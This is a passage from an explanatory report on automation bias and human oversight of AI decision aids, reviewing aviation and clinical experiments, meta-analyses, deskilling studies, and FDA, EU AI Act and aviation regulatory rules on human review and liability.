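Testing people by giving them a faulty aid and counting what they miss draws heavily on aviation research from the 1990s. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer that announced events and recommended a response.

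Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, states that the computer failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a false instruction on 6 others. The experimenters had told the students that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the computer still followed 65% of the false instructions and missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of those same events.

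The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That holds for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7% and those without it to 83.7%. The aid was right on 88 events, and the students who had it got 83.0 of those right on average, plus 5.6 of the other 12. Together they did very slightly better than the aid alone, even though they missed many events that they would have noticed without it. (The 5.6 may be a little generous, because for the unannounced events any response counted as noticing, even a wrong one.)

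What people say about an aid does not reliably predict how they use it. The students believed that the computer caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, but they still relied on it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related test in which nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other signs of an engine fire were available. The same pilots later answered in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

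Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference. Telling students during training that they must verify instructions did not significantly help either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of false instructions students followed to 2.6 of 6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These were students in short sessions, and the second crew member also had multiplication problems to do. Even so, a hospital that plans to rely on a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder should test whether it works.

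The missed events are the harder problem, because users have nothing to question when the aid raises no alert. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in healthcare, argue that attributing these misses to "over-reliance" can lead organisations to the wrong remedy, usually training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. For instance, if an aid usually catches problems, it can be reasonable for users to spend less time looking where it has raised no alert.

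### A hundred experiments compared

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

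| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
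| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 34 results were for creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

Two tasks from one experiment show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging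 when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use these results in *Humanwashing* to argue that the phrase "human in the loop" gives people false assurance, and that anyone who uses it should have to show what effect the human has. They also infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which does not follow, because the loss of 0.54 is relative to the AI alone. The combinations in which the AI was better than the human gained 0.74 over people working alone, which is more than the average gain.

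The meta-analysis has important limits. Its results varied enormously between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Picking the better of two measured scores after the fact also tends to make the baseline slightly too high. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis contains little evidence about other ways to divide the work. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant. The models are also old, and AI has improved so much since 2023 that many tasks in which people used to do better than AI have probably moved into the group where combining the two reduces accuracy.

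A later synthesis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had much less evidence to draw on, with ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two could be pooled for scores on diagnosis and management. Together they showed that clinicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians alone. The predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is almost useless for predicting the effect at a particular hospital. Clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone.

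The best evidence of benefit comes from a narrower task, reading breast X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial shows that AI support improved on standard practice, but it does not show how much the radiologists added, because no group had its X-rays read by AI alone.

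### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to how well doctors and AI perform together. In its trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett's later trial got better results from doctors on the same cases. Neither trial deliberately included errors in the model's advice, so they could not show how well doctors cope when the model is wrong.

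*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors who received the altered advice scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

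This average probably understates the harm from reading a wrong answer. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* also reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice, so the average includes some who never read it. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

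*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment that did have such a baseline. In it, 223 healthcare professionals made simulated diagnoses. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 doctors with AI training. Again, three of six cases came with planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The researchers based the ratings and traffic lights on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

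The result is encouraging, but the trial could not separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. An error inserted by a researcher may also be easier for other models to detect than a natural error that they share. A buyer should test such a warning on the aid's natural errors before relying on it.

Chanda and colleagues used the natural errors of CORA, a system they built that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives an answer with its sources. In the experiment, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and kept or changed their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

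In the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The doctors' final answer was wrong in 67 of those 644 (10%) and right in 31 of the 92 that CORA got wrong (34%). By the formula, the doctors would have needed to correct more than 73% of CORA's errors to do better than CORA alone.

The sources helped when CORA was right and hurt when it was wrong. Doctors whose own answer was wrong switched to CORA's right one in 77% of cases when they thought a source supported it, and in 34% when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally. The results still suggest that a test in which all the system's errors are obvious will make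 users look more careful than they are. Tests should include wrong answers that come with relevant, convincing evidence.

### A procedure for buyers

These studies suggest a test that a hospital or airline could run before it buys an aid.

1. **Settle the right answers first.** Experts should agree on them without seeing the aid's output, since it could sway them too.
2. **Measure users alone, the aid alone and both together.** If users answer each case alone and then again with the aid, as in the CORA experiment, some of the gain may come from thinking twice. It is better for each user to do half the cases with the aid and half without, and for other users to do the reverse.
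3. **Include enough cases in which the aid fails.** Some should be wrong answers and others silent failures, in which the aid misses a problem and raises no alert.
4. **Recruit the people who will use it, and give them their usual workload.** The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it.
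5. **Report *r* and *c* separately,** along with any serious harm that an accepted error would have caused.
6. **Repeat the test after some months of use,** including a session without the aid.

The third step needs enough cases in which the aid is wrong. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, 300 ordinary cases will include only about 30 errors. If users correct 9 of them, the true correction rate could plausibly be from about 15% to nearly 50%, so the test could not show whether users meet the 45% threshold. With 200 errors and the same 30% rate, the range narrows to about 24% to 36%. The range will be wider if a few users account for most of the corrections.

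The results of a test with so many errors have to be reweighted to the normal error rate. If the aid is wrong in 200 of 400 test cases, and users answer correctly in 95% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong, their raw score is 62.5%. At a normal error rate of 10%, the same behaviour gives 88.5%. But users who see errors in half the cases will probably become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in ordinary work. A second, longer test with errors at their normal frequency would show how much difference this makes.

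A buyer can't replace the fourth step with published findings. For example, *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

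### Whether skills fade

The last step matters because *c* can change. Users who correct 30% of an aid's errors in the first month may correct fewer after a year of agreeing with it, and may also do worse when the software is down. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983, but long-term evidence on AI is still scarce.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2025 study in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. After they began using AI routinely, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

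A fall of six points would be serious, because doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the AI. Something else may have changed between the periods, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were. Once AI became routine, the patients doctors examined without it may also have differed from those they examined before. The review treats the result as a signal for further research, and the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution.

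A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI aid. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
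|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the aid's removal than before it.

The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the 2025 study. Most of the experienced doctors used the aid for only 100 to 300 examinations, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer after it was removed. Like the earlier study, the trial compared periods in a fixed order. Pedersen and colleagues show that using an AI aid for a time doesn't inevitably make doctors worse at the task, but a few years of daily use could have a different effect.

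A hospital could get better evidence by giving an aid to a randomly chosen half of its doctors first and testing all of its doctors without the aid every six months. Changes in patients or workload would then affect both halves alike.

### Signals to watch after launch

No test before purchase can cover everything that happens later, because patients change, suppliers update their models, and users change their habits. AI-assisted services also depend on people continuing to check the output well, and a brief from AHRQ, a US health agency, warns that they do not always do so. Most software can log how people use it, but nearly every figure in the log has at least two possible explanations.

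| Signal | Welcome explanation | Unwelcome explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users rarely override the aid | It is nearly always right | They have stopped checking |
| Users often override it | They know things it does not | They distrust a good aid |
| Decisions get faster | The aid saves work | Users skip the checks |
| Users consult it more | They find it useful | They can no longer manage without it |
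| Users make few changes to its drafts | The drafts are good | They send drafts unread |
| Staff report few incidents | There are few errors | Nobody notices the silent failures |
| Users rate it highly | It improves their decisions | It is pleasant to use |

The last row is a real risk because people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment tended to like the most protective designs least.

Researchers often evaluate AI that drafts replies to patients' messages by measuring how much clinicians change the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. Researchers often measure these edits with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the draft into the message the clinician sent. It is a poor measure of safety, because correcting a dose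 from 50 mg to 5 mg takes a single deletion, while rewriting a greeting to sound friendlier may take thirty changes.

The override rate is just as hard to interpret, because two wards can have nearly the same rate even if one makes far more wrong decisions. Suppose one ward's aid is right 90% of the time, and the nurses reject 1% of its right answers and correct 5% of its wrong ones. They override it in 1.4% of cases, and 89.6% of their decisions are right. On another ward, the aid is right 99% of the time, and the nurses also reject 1% of its right answers but correct half of its wrong ones. They override it in 1.5% of cases, and 98.5% of their decisions are right.

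To tell the two wards apart, the manager has to look at cases in which nurses accepted the advice. If experts reviewed a random sample of 200 such cases from each ward, without seeing the aid's answers, they would find about 19 errors on the first ward and about 1 on the second.

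## What regulators require and who answers for the decision

A hospital that has tested an aid with its own staff still needs to know which rules apply to the aid and who is responsible for a wrong decision. Regulators have adopted much of the human-factors guidance. In the United States, software that lets clinicians check the basis of its advice can be exempt from medical device regulation. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI will have to make it possible for people to oversee it. Both sets of rules rely on a person to review the software's output, but neither sets a minimum for how many errors that person should catch.

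### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but its four criteria come from the law. To qualify, software must meet all of them:

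1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

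Software that fails a criterion remains a device. Its maker can still sell it but normally has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated it. The output should also show what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. Much of this resembles the FAA's 2001 items on certainty and source data. To avoid overloading clinicians, makers should put the most relevant information first and make the rest available as detail.

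Two of the FDA's examples show that documentation can determine whether a program counts as a device. Both programs rank treatments using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can qualify for the exemption. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

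An FDA official said at the public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. A model's written reasoning is a doubtful basis for that review because it may leave out what produced the answer. Guideline passages and patient data that the clinician can check are a better basis.

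### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options. A list of treatments qualifies, even a ranked one, but a specific diagnosis or directive does not. Under an exception in place since January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

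The guidance gives examples of this exception but does not define when only one option is appropriate. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors often have more than one reasonable choice. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the flight-planning experiment, in which a single early suggestion drew pilots towards a poor route.

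Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for the exception, but not if it predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. Officials said at the briefing, however, that a 24-hour forecast does not always fail, because the criterion depends on how soon the clinician has to decide.

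Regulating urgent advice more strictly makes sense because a clinician with no time to think cannot serve as the safeguard. The maker therefore has to show that the software is reliable enough.

The FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The criteria in the law did not change, but the FDA's interpretation did:

- It introduced the exception for single recommendations.
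- It now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion, where previously it also did so under the third.
- It clarified that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a "pattern", while repeated measurements do.
- It accepted that information can count as medical even if clinicians do not commonly discuss it, provided that accepted sources support its relevance.
- It added the advice about plain language and information overload.

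The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems and on organisations that use them. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

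- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

These abilities cover much of what Christoffersen and Woods called observability and directability. Article 26 also requires the hospital or other organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

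The item on automation bias requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency. Awareness does not necessarily prevent it, as Skitka's experiments showed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 14 unchanged but postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

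Some systems will be exempt from Article 14 for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The European Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where, so the final rules for medical devices are not yet certain.

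The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now support its development but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A sepsis alert under both sets of rules

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. Suppose a hospital's software reads vital signs and blood results and sometimes sends a nurse the message "Probable sepsis. Call the doctor now."

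| FDA criterion | Result for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably met with occasional routine readings, but not with hourly ones |
| 2. Medical information | Met if the readings do not form a pattern |
| 3. Recommendations, not directives | Not met, because the alert names one condition and tells the nurse what to do |
| 4. Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent |

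The alert is therefore a device, and the FDA lists sepsis alarms as an example of one. Changing the message to "Consider sepsis, pneumonia or dehydration" might satisfy the third criterion, but the decision would still be urgent. The exception for single recommendations doesn't apply either, because it only covers software that meets the other three criteria.

The sepsis alert is probably high-risk under the EU AI Act. Software for diagnosing disease is a medical device under EU law, and the Act treats it as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. A sepsis alert would almost certainly need that assessment, since a wrong decision could be fatal. Article 14 would then apply from 2 August 2028. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so emergency department triage software could come under the rules from December 2027.

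A provider could address each item in Article 14 with a document or a button, but that would not show that nurses can oversee the alert.

| The nurse must be able to | Formal provision | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its limits | The manual lists patients for whom it is unreliable | Nurses recognise such patients on the ward |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes a warning | Nurses catch false alerts and missed cases in a test |
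| Interpret the output | A note explains the risk score | Nurses can tell a high risk from a faulty reading |
| Override it | The screen has a "dismiss" button | Nurses have the authority to use it and do so when the alert is wrong |
| Stop it | An administrator can switch it off | Night staff can reach the administrator and know how to check patients without the software |

### A chance to review, and the means to do it

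Suppose the doctor on call receives 30 sepsis alerts in a ten-hour night. Reading each record and examining the patient takes 15 minutes, so checking all 30 would take seven and a half hours. She will probably check some and accept or dismiss the rest. The hospital can show that she was free to reject every alert, but not that she had time to judge them all.

Non-urgent advice can have the same problem. If the cancer program gave a doctor 12 study reports that each took 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take four hours for one patient. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that clinicians will have enough time and training. It notes that makers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether their software meets the fourth criterion. At the briefing, however, officials said they had no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. An obvious measure would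 be the share of the software's errors that clinicians correct.

Baum and Laux argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that oversight in the legal sense requires a person to be actually prepared and able to intervene, not merely in a position to do so. They distinguish a "gate", a person who must approve every output, from a "switch", a person who can change a process that would otherwise run by itself. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

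In the sepsis example, no patient gets antibiotics unless the doctor orders them. But when the software misses a case, the patient can go untreated without anyone having approved that. Effective oversight therefore also requires someone to check patients for whom the software has raised no alert. A "dismiss" button and an explanation of each alert help only with the patients it has flagged.

### Collaborators in Europe, tools in America

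Aviation regulators disagree about how to describe AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the user. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels, which it divides further in its detailed guidance.

| EASA level | Relationship with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
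| 1: assistance | The AI supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides |
| 2A: cooperation | The AI decides or acts under human oversight, to help the user reach the user's goal |
| 2B: collaboration | The AI decides or acts under human oversight, and works with the user towards a shared goal |
| 3: advanced automation | The AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

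Most decision aids belong at Level 1. EASA uses the language of teamwork for systems that can also decide or act automatically.

The US regulator, the FAA, warns against such language. One principle in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety is "Treat AI as a tool, not a human." The FAA wants people to understand clearly what AI is and who is responsible. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, designers must separate the responsibilities they assign to people from the requirements they assign to systems.

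The two positions differ less in practice than in wording. Klein and his colleagues wanted a machine to signal when it could no longer do its part in joint work. An engineer following the FAA's advice could write the same behaviour as a requirement: "The system shall display a warning when a sensor fails." EASA does not assume that teamwork settles who is responsible, and it holds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions and who answers for the decisions of highly automated systems.

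EASA also varies its demands depending on how thoroughly people check a tool's output. Organisations may not have to qualify an AI tool (formally show that it is fit for use) if they fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. This approach resembles the FDA's fourth criterion and has the same weakness, because the lighter treatment is justified only if people actually do the checks.

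Much of this is still provisional. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments on a further paper about advanced automation until August 2026. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

The US nuclear regulator's interface guidance covers decision aids too, and the FAA drew on it for its 2001 guidelines.

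### When the nearest person takes the blame

A person who makes the final decision may take the blame for a system they could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The China Airlines dive, for which investigators mainly blamed the captain, gives some grounds for this worry. So does the 737 MAX, whose pilots were supposed to correct software that their manual did not mention.

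Liu and Wu (2026) note in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* that current arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician, even when the harm began with technical or organisational failures. They suggest that this may make doctors defensive and hinder their work with AI.

A fairer arrangement would make people and organisations answer for what they can control. In the sepsis example, the supplier would answer if the software missed many patients it was supposed to detect. The hospital would answer for sending 30 alerts to one doctor, and the doctor for dismissing an alert she had the time and information to check. The AI Act similarly gives providers and users separate duties, but these do not settle who compensates an injured patient.

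Some scholars argue that clinicians should bear full liability because patient safety depends on it. Someone who must answer for an error has a strong reason to look for it. Dividing responsibility could weaken that reason if each party expects another to check.

### A trial of four arrangements

Liu and Wu tested this with licensed doctors in an online experiment between December 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The doctors read ten cases adapted from Chinese medical licensing questions, half easy and half difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change their own.

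The control group received no special instructions about responsibility. The "full responsibility" group read that the clinician was responsible, while the "equal responsibility" group read that clinicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic responsibility" group saw reminders about accountability when the clinician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
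|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or one more correct diagnosis in every eight. Full responsibility made no detectable difference, but the interval runs from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 9.8, so liability could still have an effect. The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was clearly larger than the control group's.

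The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, with no significant difference between them. This makes the results harder to explain, because the equal group ended up the least accurate and the dynamic group the most. Liu and Wu suggest that doctors who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, while reminders prompt them to check. They did not measure how responsible the doctors felt or report how often GPT-5.2 was right. Doctors in the equal group also rated the collaboration more highly than the control group did, so users' opinions were again a poor guide to performance.

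The dynamic arrangement changed both when doctors received a reminder and what they read about responsibility. A message saying "You and the AI disagree. Check the case again." might have worked just as well, but no group in the trial received one. The confidence figures also need caution. Liu and Wu define the gap as an absolute difference, but the dynamic group's average of 0.040 had a standard deviation of 0.084. With ten cases per doctor, these figures are hard to explain unless some doctors' overconfidence cancelled out others' underconfidence, so individual doctors probably judged their own accuracy less well than the average suggests.

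A few lines of text produced a 22-point difference between two groups of 24, a result that also needs repeating before a hospital relies on it. The doctors knew which arrangement they had, and no patient or lawsuit depended on their answers. Liu and Wu recorded their plan publicly before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. They acknowledge that doctors might start to ignore such reminders over time. Doctors whose diagnosis matched the AI's went straight on to the next case without a reminder, so this design cannot help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

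## Choosing between a partner, a tool and a system that decides alone

The doctors in Liu and Wu's trial shared every decision with the AI, no matter which arrangement of responsibility they read about. Researchers disagree about whether people and AI should share decisions at all, and those who favour sharing disagree about whether the AI should be a partner or remain a tool.

### The case for a partner

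Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and two colleagues set out the partner view in 2004, calling for machines that keep common ground with the people they work with. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, compare such work to playing a duet, where the notes may be the same as in a solo but each player also has to follow the other. Some of this coordination is unavoidable, for instance when one party needs what the other produces. The rest is optional, such as a warning or a remark about something unexpected. Norman's imaginary first officer supplies the optional kind when he wonders aloud why he is correcting more and more.

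Johnson and Vera object to treating AI as a replacement for people, because those who do so often compare real human failures with an imagined perfect machine. Most airline accidents are blamed on people, but that statistic leaves out the accidents that people prevent. Johnson and Vera cite a 2013 report in which airline pilots said they resolved a safety-critical situation on about one flight in five. An aircraft without a crew would have to handle those situations, although the figure doesn't show how many of them today's automation could resolve.

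Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which sells AI under the name Copilot, defend a more hierarchical version in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. Their co-pilot converses, takes some initiative and backs up the user, but "the co-pilot is not the pilot". The user assigns its tasks, can take them back and answers for the result. They concede that human oversight does not always improve results, since machines can be more accurate at diagnosis and prediction. They want a person in charge partly to make clear who is accountable. They would accept automation without detailed oversight where people understand the system well and little is at stake.

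### The case for a tool

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, writes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He thinks Sheridan and Verplank's scale misled designers because each step up gives the machine more to do and the person less control. He instead puts automation and human control on separate axes.

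| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | A surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer cuts |
| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap | An airbag, anti-lock brakes, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman argues that designers should usually, but not always, combine high human control with high automation. People play the piano for the satisfaction of doing it themselves, and an airbag has to act before anyone could approve it. The amount of human control a task needs can also change. For example, machines could run lifts with little human control once engineers had standardised lift shafts.

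Shneiderman warns against too much automation, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX, and against too much human control. Aircraft designers guard against the second danger by locking the reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

The two axes work well for a device that a person steers continuously, but less well for a single yes-or-no decision, where either a person or the system must make the final choice. A doctor can also have full formal control over an AI whose errors she cannot detect, and Shneiderman gives no way to tell whether that counts as high or low control.

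Billings and Woods were cautious about partnership for a different reason. They thought people and machines would always be unequal in their ability to coordinate, which would make mixed teams hard to design. Woods still helped write the ten challenges for making machines better at coordinating. Shneiderman quotes a rule that Woods and others published in 2004 and named after the roboticist Robin Murphy. According to this rule, any robot will turn out less autonomous than its designers intended, and people will then lack good ways to coordinate with it.

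Other critics object to what the word "collaboration" hides. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that the term gives AI credit for work by the people behind it, many of them poorly treated workers in the Global South. Fox and Shorey (2025), in *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, point to a New York Times report on Amazon's plans to automate 75% of its US warehouse and logistics operations. Amazon's internal documents avoided the terms "automation" and "AI" and presented the change as collaboration.

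In 2026, Wilson and colleagues made a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" and pointed out that it can have legal consequences. Some rights under EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a nominal reviewer may deprive people of those rights without improving any decision.

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same judgement. In their view, radiologists who see an AI's answer do not know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three alternatives:

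- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

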